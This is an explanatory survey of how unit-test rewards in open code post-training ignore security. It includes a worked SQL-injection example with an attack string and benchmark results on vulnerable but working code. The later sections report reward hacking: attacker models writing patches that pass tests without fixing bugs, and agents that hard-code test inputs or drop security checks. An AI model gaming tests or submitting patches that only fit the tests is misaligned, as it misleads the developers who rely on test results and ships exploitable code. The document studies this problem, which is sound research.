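# Unit-test and functional-correctness rewards that ignore security in open code post-training

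## What does a code reward measure, and why can a vulnerable program pass its tests?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text, including program code, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI run on such models. Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then post-train it to make it useful for tasks such as coding. Some developers publish their post-training methods, including the data and training code, so that outsiders can study or rerun these open recipes. For code, most open recipes score what the model writes by running it against tests. A program that passes can still contain a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker make the program do what its owner did not intend.

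Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to tasks. Next comes training on preference data, which consists of pairs or ratings of answers that show which ones people, or another model, liked better. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. The last step is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The order varies between recipes, and some skip a step. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have tried all of these methods to make models write safer code.

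### From a reward to a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, the reward is the number that a training system gives to an answer. For code, software can compute it. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, describe the usual arrangement. Each task comes with functional tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check that it does what the task asks. The training system rewards an answer that passes and penalizes one that fails. A tests-only reward depends on functional tests alone and has no term for security. Robeyns and Aitchison note that such a reward also leaves out maintainability, reliability and efficient resource use.

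The training software then shifts the network's weights slightly, so that the tokens of high-scoring answers become more probable the next time a similar task comes up. Two algorithms are common for this:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward, then makes answers that beat the prediction more likely and answers that fall short of it less likely. It also limits how far the probabilities move in one update, because a large jump on a few noisy scores can damage the model.
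- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the second network: the model writes a group of answers to the same task, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, under a limit much like PPO's.

In both algorithms, test results affect the weights only through the reward. If two programs get the same reward, the update has no basis for favoring either.

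### Two versions of one lookup function

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the rows of a database table, `users`, in which the name matches a given name. SQL is the language in which programs query such databases. Here are two answers in Python:

```python
# Version A: pastes the name into the query
def find_user(cur, name):
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
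    return cur.fetchall()

# Version B: passes the name as a parameter
def find_user(cur, name):
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
    return cur.fetchall()
```

In version B the question mark is a placeholder. The program passes the name to the database separately, as a value, so no character in it can change the structure of the query. *Extract placeholders howto from sqlite3 tutorial*, a revision of the documentation for Python's built-in database module, recommends this form and attaches the comment "Never do this -- insecure!" to a query like version A.

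The functional tests use three ordinary names. The table contains alice and bob, among many others, and has no dave:

```python
assert find_user(cur, "alice") == [("alice", "alice@example.com")]
assert find_user(cur, "bob")   == [("bob", "bob@example.com")]
assert find_user(cur, "dave")  == []
```

Both versions pass all three, and a tests-only reward gives each of them full marks, 1 out of 1. Now an attacker types `x' OR 'a'='a` into the name field. Version A builds this query:

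```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

The quotation mark after the x closes the string early, and the database parses the rest as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition holds for every row and the function returns the whole table. Version B looks for a user whose name is literally `x' OR 'a'='a`, finds nobody and returns an empty list. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the reference entry on SQL injection, shows the same attack on a C# query. It also describes a worse variant for databases that accept several commands at once, in which the attacker closes the string and then appends a command that deletes the table's contents.

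Suppose that in one GRPO training step, the model writes version A twice, version B once, and a version C whose entire body is `return []`. Version C passes the test for dave and fails the other two. If an answer must pass every test to earn a reward, the four rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Both copies of A and the copy of B each get an advantage of +0.58, while C gets −1.73. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed would raise C's score to a third, but A and B would still get equal rewards.

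The step reinforces A, the unsafe answer. In the formula that Robeyns and Aitchison give, every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage, so the tokens that paste the name into the query are reinforced as much as the ones that fetch the rows. The group also holds two copies of A and one of B, so the step reinforces the unsafe form twice and the safe form once. In a case like this, an equal reward for both forms will tend to entrench whichever one the model already writes more often. Once all four answers pass, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model stops learning from the task and keeps whichever habit it had by then.

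### Why more tests of the same kind do not help

A functional test checks that a program does what is wanted on a list of inputs, whereas security requires that it do nothing unwanted on any possible input, including those designed by an attacker. Version A would also pass three thousand more tests that use names made of letters.

The boundary between the two is not sharp. MITRE's entry mentions the surname O'Reilly, a legitimate value that contains an apostrophe. Version A breaks on that name because the apostrophe leaves the query malformed, and a tester who happened to include it would catch the error. Version A is therefore also functionally wrong, but on inputs that the three tests don't cover. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) accordingly calls code that passes its tests "functionally plausible" and avoids the word "correct".

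Such luck is much less likely with other flaws. Santos de Moura and colleagues inspected code from seven model families by hand and found programs that check the signature on a login token with the right key but accept any algorithm of the same type. These programs still handle every legitimate token correctly. They also found that recent models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek solve one text-search task by treating the caller's search term as a regular expression, a small pattern language, and matching it against text that the caller also supplies. Ordinary searches work, but an attacker can craft a pattern and text that together tie up the machine. A test that only compares the returned value has nothing to compare while the program is still running.

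A related problem is that most tasks in ordinary coding benchmarks involve no security-critical operation, as Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) observe in *CWEval*, a benchmark that tests function and security on the same program. Sorting a list, for example, has no counterpart to versions A and B. When Robeyns and Aitchison wanted to reward code quality, they found three standard problem sets too self-contained and algorithmic to raise issues such as credential handling, so they generated their own problems.

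When a task does involve such an operation, pairs like A and B are easy to construct. Peng and colleagues wrote 119 tasks in five programming languages, each with a reference program that passes every functional and security test and at least one other program that passes every functional test but fails a security test. They kept words such as "safe" out of the task descriptions to imitate a user who knows little about security. Training tests that check only what such a description asks for would also leave out security.

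### How researchers check for flaws

Researchers name flaws consistently by using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of weakness types maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, in which SQL injection is CWE-89. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* distinguishes a weakness, which is a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability, from a vulnerability, which is an instance in a specific product that an attacker can exploit. Version A has the weakness as soon as the model writes it, and it becomes a vulnerability when a product passes it names typed by strangers.

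Static analyzers such as CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit look for flaws in source code without running it. A false positive is a warning about safe code, for example when the analyzer does not recognize that the program validates its input. A false negative is a real flaw that the analyzer misses, for example when the dangerous query sits inside a library whose code it cannot inspect. Peng and colleagues show that a single CodeQL rule about checking web addresses makes both errors. It catches two insecure versions, misses two others that differ only slightly, and flags a secure one.

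A security test runs a program on an attacker's input and fails it if the attack works. For the lookup function one line is enough:

```python
assert find_user(cur, "x' OR 'a'='a") == []
```

Such a test checks what the program does, regardless of how the code is written. It can also check things that functional tests normally ignore. The security tests in CWEval, for example, check running time, invalid memory access and damage to stored data. But for each task, somebody has to know the attack and write a test for it. Developers can avoid this work by training a language model, called a vulnerability judge, to classify code as vulnerable or not and using its output as a reward, but the judge makes mistakes.

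A combined reward has one part for functional correctness and one for security. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives the simplest form, R = αR_func + βR_sec, where α and β are the weights. If both weights are one half, the functional part is all-or-nothing, and the security part is the one-line security test above, the three versions score as follows.

| Version | Functional tests | Security test | Tests-only reward | Combined reward |
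|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, pastes the name | 3 of 3 | fails | 1 | 0.5 |
| B, passes a parameter | 3 of 3 | passes | 1 | 1 |
| C, always returns an empty list | 1 of 3 | passes | 0 | 0.5 |

In the same group of four answers, B's advantage is now +1.73 and the advantage of each copy of A falls from +0.58 to −0.58, so the update raises the probability of B relative to A.

Version C is useless, but it ties with A because a function that returns nothing doesn't leak anything. A reward that measured only security would score C the same as B. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, and Wu and colleagues guard against this form of it because "empty code would always be 'safe'".

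For the same reason, researchers judge models by the joint rate, the share of generated programs that both work and pass the security check. Of the four answers, three pass the functional tests (A twice, and B) and two pass the security test (B and C). Only B passes both, so the joint rate is one in four, whereas the average of the two separate rates is 62.5 percent. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026), a survey, warns that such averages can hide a catastrophic failure in either function or security. It also stresses that code without analyzer warnings is not necessarily secure, so a joint rate means little unless we know how security was checked.

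Benchmarks often report the joint rate for several attempts. CWEval's func-sec@k, for example, is the probability that at least one of k attempts both works and is secure. If c of n sampled programs meet both conditions, the estimate for one task is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With n = 4 and c = 1, the estimate is 1/4 for one attempt and 1/2 for two. The k = 1 rate is the relevant one for developers who accept the first answer they get.

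Security tests, like functional tests, check only the inputs they contain. Suppose a version D pastes the name into the query as A does, but first returns an empty list if the name contains the word OR in capitals with a space on either side. It passes all three functional tests and the security test, but an attacker who types `or` in lower case, which SQL treats the same way, gets the whole table. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of failure in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*. They divided each task's tests by type of behaviour or attack, let the models work with one part and hid the rest until final scoring. Under every method they ran on all three benchmarks, some programs that passed all the visible tests, including the security tests, failed the hidden ones.

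## How often is code that passes its tests still vulnerable?

How often models write code like version A depends on the task, and researchers have measured it on tasks ranging from single functions to whole source trees. The most informative studies run functional and security tests on the same program and report two quantities. The functionality-security gap is the share of programs that work minus the share that both work and are secure (the joint rate), in percentage points. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that fail the security tests, which is (p − b)/p if p programs work and b of those are also secure. For the four answers to the lookup task, the gap is 75 − 25 = 50 points and the conditional vulnerability rate is two thirds. As models improve, the gap can widen while the conditional rate falls.

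### Single functions

Santos de Moura and colleagues ran CWEval's 119 tasks on 32 models from seven families, with three successive releases per family. They drew 100 programs per task from each model, 380,800 in all. They measured the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that both work and are secure. When each family's newest flagship gets one attempt per task, this gap ranges from 13 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's code passes the functional tests 94 percent of the time, but only about 66 percent of its programs are also secure, so roughly three in ten of its working programs fail the security test.

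The failures cluster in a few weakness types. Nearly every model fails on log injection, where a program logs an outsider's message without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. A functional test that checks for the message in the log will still pass.

### Features in real repositories

CWEval's tasks are short. Coding agents, which are language models that can open files, run commands and revise their work, now add features to large existing projects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built the SusVibes benchmark to test agents on features that human programmers had once implemented insecurely. Its 186 tasks come from open-source Python projects whose maintainers later fixed the flaw. The construction relies on SWE-agent, an open agent framework, and goes as follows:

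1. The pipeline starts from the commit (a recorded change to the code) that fixed a vulnerability, and discards it if the maintainers did not change any tests at the same time. It then steps back to the version just before the fix, which still contains the flaw.
2. Tests that the maintainers added with the fix become the security tests. The tests that already covered the feature become the functional tests.
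3. One agent deletes the feature from the vulnerable version, and another writes a feature request based on the deleted code. Since that code predates the fix, the request does not give the fix away.
4. A third agent checks that the request covers every line of the secure implementation. If some lines go beyond it, the pipeline deletes a larger part of the code and writes a new request.

Zhao and colleagues then run the functional and security tests on three versions of each project. The version without the feature must fail both sets, the vulnerable version must pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed version must pass both. They also check each security test by hand and rewrite those that only one particular implementation could pass.

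One task is to write the function that Django, a Python web framework, uses to check a password against its stored hash. An agent wrote a version that returns immediately when the password is missing or unusable. The secure version runs a dummy check in those cases to keep the response time nearly constant. With the agent's version, an attacker can time the responses to work out which usernames exist.

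Zhao and colleagues tested twelve combinations of agent framework and model. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet solved the most tasks. Of its solutions, 57.0 percent worked, but only 11.8 percent both worked and were secure, so 79.3 percent of the working ones were vulnerable. SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate of solutions that were both working and secure, at 12.9 percent. These runs already included a general reminder to consider security.

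In 2026 Ilya Kabanov, who heads the research organization The Weather Report, reran the benchmark on four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash. Checkmarx, which sells application security testing, states on the report's page, *Capability Without Security*, that it initiated and funded the work and that The Weather Report kept full control over the design, analysis and conclusions. According to Checkmarx's summary, *Zombie CVEs*, the agents produced working code on 83 to 95 percent of 200 tasks and code that was both working and secure on 24 to 36 percent. Between 65 and 75 percent of the working patches contained the old flaw.

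Express Computer, an Indian technology outlet, also reports that 24 to 36 percent of solutions were both correct and free of the target flaw. The report's own page instead gives these figures as the share "of that code", meaning the working code, that is secure. In that case, the share of all solutions that are both correct and secure would be somewhat lower, about 20 to 34 percent. Either way, most of the working code is vulnerable.

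### Writing more of the project

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) varies how much of a project the agent has to write. Its benchmark, LSCBench, has 450 tasks, three for each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages: fill in the function that held the flaw, write the whole file, or rebuild the source tree around it. The specifications describe only what the code should do, and the agents never see the tests. Each security test replays an attack against the running program. Before accepting a task, the team confirmed that the original vulnerable code passes the functional tests and fails the security tests, while the fixed code passes both.

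Six models from 2026 passed the functional tests on 73.6 to 91.3 percent of tasks, but they passed both the functional and security tests on only 16.4 to 25.1 percent. Claude Fable 5 had the highest joint rate, yet it secured all three versions of the same vulnerability in only about 12 percent of cases. Functional scores fell on larger tasks, but the joint rate stayed level or rose from the function tasks to the source-tree tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the original vulnerable design, while one that builds a whole module chooses its own checks.

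The type of weakness made a larger difference. Pooled over the six models, 34.3 percent of attempts at memory-safety tasks produced code that was both working and secure. The rate was 2.4 percent for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses, and 0.7 percent for tasks in which the program must withhold sensitive data. A careful programmer can see from the code itself that it needs a bounds check, but which addresses a server should refuse, or which data a response may reveal, depends on a policy that the specification never states.

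The following table sets the measurements side by side. The last column is the conditional vulnerability rate.

| Benchmark and system | Tasks | Working | Working and secure | Vulnerable among working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 119 single functions | 94% | 66% | 30% |
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent | 186 features | 57% | 12% | 79% |
| SusVibes, Kabanov's four models | 200 features | 83–95% | 24–36% | 65–75% |
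| LSCBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 450 functions, files and source trees | 89% | 25% | 72% |

These figures don't estimate how much of the code that agents write in daily use is vulnerable. Every SusVibes task is a feature that a human once implemented with a vulnerability, and the LSCBench team favored vulnerabilities with large fixes in large repositories for most of its tasks. Checkmarx warns that the rate on everyday code is probably lower, because in these tasks the natural way to build the feature is vulnerable.

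### Does it help to ask for secure code?

If a reminder about security closed the gap, the problem would lie mostly in how users phrase their requests. Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such reminders on short Python tasks in *SecureForge*. They had a model write realistic coding requests from MITRE's weakness entries, removed any mention of attacks, and kept the requests for which the tested model's code triggered a warning from the analyzer Semgrep. They used another prompt to generate functional tests for each request. They then compared a plain request, a request for production-quality code, and one that also gave information about the weakness under test.

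Even with the security instructions, Semgrep flagged the models' code 23 percent of the time on average over 250 requests. In 12.7 percent of cases the code was flagged and also passed its tests, so a tests-only reward would have given full reward to more than half of the flagged programs. For OpenAI's models, the vulnerability rate among test-passing programs stayed in double digits under all of these prompts. The rates are high partly because Einstein and colleagues selected requests that lead to flaws, and the rates also depend on what one analyzer can detect.

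The same team also looked at 203 real tasks that people had given to coding agents, without selecting for flaws. In 22 of them, or 11 percent, Semgrep found at least one new problem in the changed files. This is closer to a rate for ordinary use, although it doesn't measure whether the code passed any tests.

Reminders had different effects in the agent benchmarks. On LSCBench, adding one sentence that asked for code free of plausible vulnerabilities raised GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate from 24.7 to 46.2 percent. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 gained about 16 and 17 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained one. Functional scores barely changed. In Kabanov's runs on SusVibes, a one-line reminder to follow best practices added only 1 to 8 points. The wording and the tasks differ, so the results do not directly conflict.

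More specific help also had a limited effect. When Zhao and colleagues told SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid, the joint rate rose from 11.8 to 15.1 percent. When the agent had to pick the likely weaknesses from a list, the joint rate reached 14.5 percent, but the share of working solutions fell from 57.0 to 50.0 percent. Some previously correct and secure solutions stopped working, and the team suggests the agent may have focused too much on security and too little on the requested function.

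Kabanov got better results by adding steps to the process. Having the agent list possible attacks before writing code (threat modeling) brought the joint rate to 43 to 49 percent, and a security review afterwards brought it to 47 to 56 percent. According to Checkmarx, the two steps together use about 2.5 times the tokens needed for the code alone, while Express Computer reports four to five times the computing cost. Setting the models to their highest reasoning effort added no security in a spot check and halved the number of working patches.

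### The Veracode series

The longest-running series comes from Veracode, a company that sells security scanning. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test that Veracode has given to over 150 models. Each task asks the model to complete a function from a comment, and the function can be written securely or insecurely. The tasks cover four weakness types (SQL injection, cross-site scripting, log injection and insecure cryptographic algorithms), with five tasks for each combination of language and weakness. Veracode's own static analyzer scans the completed functions.

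The security consultancy IOActive summarized the results in a July 2026 presentation, *IOA State of AI H2 2026*, which puts the share of code that passes the scan at about 55 percent, unchanged in two years, while functional correctness has passed 95 percent. The 55 percent covers only security, as judged by an analyzer, so it is not a joint rate and is not directly comparable with the figures in the table. The choice of weaknesses may also lower the average. A quarter of Veracode's tasks concern log injection, on which nearly every model in the CWEval study fails. If models do as badly on Veracode's version, the overall score can hardly rise above 75 percent, however much they improve on the other three types.

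### Signs of progress

CWEval's results are more encouraging than Veracode's, which stayed flat. In all seven model families that Santos de Moura and colleagues followed, the newest flagship writes working, secure code more often than the first one did. Every family also narrowed the gap between how often its code works and how often it is both working and secure. The narrowing was statistically significant with either one attempt per task or fifty, though no family closed the gap. On single attempts, OpenAI's gap narrowed most, by about 20 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not narrow it further.

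Some gains did not last. OpenAI's first models in the study made no out-of-bounds read errors (reading memory past the end of a buffer) in their working code, but its newest models made them. Other gains may hold only for short tasks. Server-side request forgery became rarer in every model family on CWEval, but agents almost never avoid it on LSCBench.

On SusVibes, the joint rate rose from at most 13 percent in the runs by Zhao and colleagues to between 24 and 36 percent in Kabanov's, though the comparison is rough because the task sets and agent software differ. Checkmarx describes the code as getting less safe, pointing to the gap, which widened from 38 to 63 points in one generation of the Claude line. Both descriptions can be true because the newer agents succeed at far more tasks. A larger share of all their solutions is secure, but most of the additional working solutions are not.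 Insecure patches that don't run seldom reach users, so a large gain in functional skill can put more vulnerable code into service even while the share of working patches that are vulnerable falls.

### What could produce the gap

Rewarding models only for passing tests is one plausible cause of these vulnerabilities. On LSCBench, Wu and colleagues found that agents add the protections expected of well-written code but miss those that require thinking about attackers, which "could be a consequence of" training agents to pass tests. Zhao and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from two Google models. With SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on the tasks that all four tested models solved, only 21.4 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's working solutions were secure, averaged over the three agent frameworks, compared with 30.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

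The same data also fit other explanations. Pretraining text contains a lot of insecure code. The LSCBench team's security experts read 120 failed attempts, 20 from each of six models, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 reproduced the original code most faithfully of the six. A model could pick up this habit in pretraining, before any test-based reward is applied.

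Library design also affects how often working code is vulnerable. In CWEval's tasks on login tokens, 73 percent of the working Go programs failed the security test, compared with 4 percent of the Python ones. The Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithm when decoding a token, so almost every Python answer names one.

Missing knowledge does not fully explain the problem. In several failures that Kabanov audited, the agent had written the required defense into its threat model and then submitted code without it. Einstein and colleagues cut the rate of flagged code by up to 48 percent without changing the model, by improving the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's request. A reward that ignores security could leave such knowledge unused, but so could a request that never mentions security.

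All of these studies measure finished models, which differ in their pretraining text, fine-tuning data and rewards. Isolating the effect of the reward requires training copies of one model that differ only in what the reward measures, as some of the experiments discussed later do.

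## What do open reinforcement-learning recipes for code reward?

Open recipes differ in how they turn test results into a reward, where they get their tasks, and which behaviours they penalize. These differences matter for security only if one of them would make a recipe score version B of the lookup function, which passes the name as a parameter, above version A, which pastes the name into the query.

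### Contest problems

Researchers were training code models on test results well before the current recipes. CodeRL (2022) used test results to improve CodeT5, an early code model, after ordinary fine-tuning. RLTF (2023) ran the tests during training and graded programs more finely, partly by the share of tests they passed. StepCoder (2024) had the model complete partly written solutions before writing whole ones, and updated the model only on code that the tests had executed. Under that rule, a check that runs only on malicious input is left out of the update unless a functional test happens to trigger it.

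Recipes multiplied in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model that reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers can greatly improve a model's reasoning. Many of them train on contest-style programming problems. The model card for *DeepCoder-14B-Preview*, built by the Berkeley group Agentica and the company Together AI, lists about 24,000 problems with tests, drawn from three existing collections. Training raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, from 53.0 to 60.6 percent.

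DeepCoder's reward is all-or-nothing. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, a program earned a reward only if it passed the problem's 15 most challenging tests, judged by input length, within 6 to 12 seconds. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, the reward is this strict to stop the model from printing memorized answers to the public tests or handling only the simple cases.

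Other recipes use different numbers:

- Nous Research, in *NousCoder-14B*, gives a program 1 if it passes every test, and there are hundreds of tests per problem on average. It gives −1 for a wrong answer, for running longer than 15 seconds or for using more than 4 GB of memory.
- The reward code that ByteDance (2025) published gives 1 to an accepted program and otherwise the share of tests it passed.
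- Swift's *Code Training with GRPO*, a guide for an open training library, adds a second reward for putting the code in the right format. The format reward has a weight of 0.1 and the test reward a weight of 1.0. The guide trains on a set of 10,000 Python problems from Open-R1, Hugging Face's project to reproduce DeepSeek's method.

A program that passes 14 of 15 tests gets 0 from the DeepCoder rule, −1 from the Nous rule and 0.93 from the ByteDance code. Some of these differences have no effect under GRPO, which standardizes rewards within each group. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 leaves every advantage unchanged, and so does adding a format bonus that every answer earns.

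Partial credit changes the advantages but seems to matter little to the final result. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared the all-tests reward with the fraction-passed reward on a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. The fraction-passed reward sped up early learning, but by the end it was only slightly better on single attempts and was worse when the model had many attempts per task. The model solved nearly the same problems with either reward.

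Recipe builders have worked harder on the tests than on the reward formula. In the DeepCoder project, Luo, Tan and colleagues kept only problems whose official solution passes all the tests. They found that flawed or missing tests in popular datasets produced misleading rewards that destabilized training. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Code-R1*, reached a similar conclusion using 2,000 LeetCode problems and 10,000 filtered from the larger TACO dataset, and singled out false positives, meaning rewards for wrong programs. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AceCoder*, generated more problems and tests automatically.

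*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) starts with 11,636 contest problems, each with about 100 generated tests. Because many of those tests were similar, it builds a more varied set of about 200 tests per problem to expose hidden logical errors. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to score programs without running them, because good tests are scarce.

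All this work makes the reward a better measure of whether a program solves the stated problem. Versions A and B both solve it, except for names with an apostrophe.

### Repository tasks

A second group of recipes trains agents to change existing projects. The agent submits a patch (a set of edits to the project's files), and the training system runs tests on the patched project. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) defines the reward as R(patch) if the agent submits a patch and 0 otherwise, where R is a function that scores the patch. The reward therefore accounts for security only if R measures it.

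For the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba, R is a pass or fail from tests. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, describes a pipeline that builds tasks from pull requests, the proposed changes that developers submit to a project on GitHub:

1. The pipeline takes a pull request that is linked to a reported issue, and splits the accepted change into a fix and the tests that came with it.
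2. It restores the project to its state before the fix and packages it so that an agent can work on it.
3. It writes a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail. The script must fail on the old project and pass once the fix is in place. If it doesn't, an agent repairs it.

The AI company Reflection builds many of its tasks in much the same way for Beam, a model with published weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes one of the largest such efforts, with over 100 million attempts in four weeks. The team gathered several million tasks and kept nearly one million. The tasks came from vendors, the team's own pipelines, and open sets of repository tasks such as R2E-Gym and SWE-smith.

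Reflection's reward also includes a length penalty. The reward is roughly R = c − λL, where c is the correctness score, L is the response length and λ is a weight. For contest problems, c is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. For repository tasks, c also depends on a check for cheating, described below.

The table sets out the recipes. Its last column covers the part of the recipe that the entry names.

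| Recipe | Tasks and tests | Reward | Penalties | Terms or filters for vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentica, DeepCoder | About 24,000 coding problems from three collections | Only if all 15 of the longest-input tests pass | No reward after 6–12 seconds | None on the model card |
| Liu and Zhang, Code-R1 | 2,000 LeetCode and 10,000 TACO problems | From tests; the README gives no formula | None in the README | None in the README |
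| Swift, on Open-R1 data | 10,000 Python problems | 1.0 × test reward + 0.1 × format reward | Wrong format loses the bonus | Neither of the two terms |
| Nous Research, NousCoder-14B | Contest problems, hundreds of tests each on average | 1 if all tests pass, otherwise −1 | −1 above 15 seconds or 4 GB | None in the reward |
| ByteDance, scoring code | Any dataset with tests | 1 if accepted, otherwise share of tests passed | None | None in the scoring function |
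| Reflection, Beam, contest tasks | Open sets and problems licensed from coding platforms | 1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0 | Length cost | None in the coding sections |
| Reflection, Beam, repository tasks | Mined changes, generated features, vendor tasks, open sets | Correctness score if the tests pass | Length cost; correctness set to 0 for cheating | None in the coding sections |
| Qwen Team, repository tasks | GitHub pull requests | Pass or fail | Penalty for suspicious steps | Not among the task criteria or monitored behaviours |

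### Why the tasks matter as much as the formula

Swift's guide includes one of its training problems, which asks for a program that reads lists of binary words such as 0001 and 1000 and prints a few numbers. The program has no users, stores no data, holds no secrets and opens no connections, so it has no unsafe version. Adding a perfect security term to the reward would change little on such a task, because every answer would get the same security score.

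There are two partial exceptions. The first is that contests limit running time and memory, so programs that become very slow on large inputs fail the tests, and attackers can exploit such slowness to tie up a server. But the tests use only inputs that the problem allows, so they would miss a flaw like the one in CWEval's text-search task. The second is C++, the language of many contest programs. A contestant can safely reserve memory for exactly the largest input that the problem statement permits, but the same habit in a network service lets an attacker write past the end of the buffer. Reflection makes all its contest tasks available in C++ and 70 percent of them in Python as well, so Beam may have had many chances to learn this habit.

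For about a quarter of Beam's training run, Reflection used only mathematics, science and contest problems, and the model's scores on software-engineering benchmarks held steady. Practice on contest problems may therefore have little direct effect on how a model writes database queries, although skills do carry over between domains. For example, Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before Reflection added any search or browsing tasks.

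Repository tasks contain code that an attacker could reach, such as login endpoints, cookies and database queries. Whether a reward reflects their security depends on who wrote the tests. In the Qwen pipeline, the tests come from the pull request, so they check what its author had in mind. If the author added a feature with an unnoticed flaw, the flawed code passes by construction. If the pull request repaired a vulnerability, its tests may include the attack, in which case a tests-only reward happens to check for that vulnerability in that one task.

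Reflection's generated tasks are less likely to include security tests. An agent picks a substantial feature in a working project, deletes it along with its tests, and writes a request to rebuild it. Hidden tests then check the rebuilt feature. Zhao and colleagues built SusVibes in much the same way, but added the tests that came with the fix for each security flaw. Without those tests, an agent that rebuilt the feature with the original flaw would still pass.

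### What repository tests let through

Tests can also accept patches that do not do what the task asks. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each task has a reference fix and tests. The audit covered 49 tasks from two projects, the web framework Django and the astronomy library Astropy, and went as follows:

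1. A language model plays the attacker. It receives the bug report, the tests that a fix must turn from failing to passing, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It then proposes up to three patches that should pass the tests without solving the problem.
2. The patches in which the attacker has enough confidence run against the task's tests.
3. Rajan compares each passing patch with the reference fix and discards it if the two match apart from trivial differences.
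4. For the remaining patches, another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. If the patch and the reference fix give different results on any of them, the task counts as hackable.

With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, patches passed the tests on 14 of the 49 tasks. On three of those, the only passing patches were the reference fix, so 11 tasks, or 22.4 percent, were hackable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate averaged 57.8 percent over three runs. The hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and is likely to rise as models improve.

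The 57.8 percent overstates what a model would find during training, where it doesn't see the reference fix. When Rajan withheld the 30 lines, the rate fell to 32.0 percent. A different result is also not always wrong, since a bug can have several valid fixes. If we count only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, the rates with the reference lines shown are 8.2 percent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 percent for Sonnet 5.5.

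Some of the accepted patches blatantly fit the tests. One sets the variables for encrypted connections only when the files have the exact names used in the test. In a similar attack on SWE-bench Pro V2, a newer benchmark that its maintainers had spent 404 hours repairing, Sonnet 5.5 implemented a security option for untrusted arguments that rejects only the two arguments in the tests and lets any other dangerous argument through. Version D of the lookup function was similar, since it recognized one spelling of the attack.

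Rajan used an attacker model instructed to cheat to show what the tests permit, and also examined what agents had actually done in two public training sets. SWE-smith inserts bugs into working projects and has agents repair them. It released 5,016 agent runs that had been used to fine-tune a model, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches alongside the correct fix, and 169 (19.4 percent) gave different results on an input that the task describes. A model reviewed those 169 and judged 60 of them, or 6.9 percent of the 873, to be wrong fixes. The same procedure on R2E-Gym's released runs, whose tasks come from real project changes, found 26 wrong fixes out of 485 (5.4 percent).

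A few of these wrong fixes weaken security. In SWE-smith's data, an agent wrote a login-token endpoint without the earlier checks for an encrypted connection and the signature method. In R2E-Gym's data, a patch sends a cookie to every subdomain of a site even when the developer has switched that off. The models fine-tuned on these datasets were trained on the patches as examples of good work.

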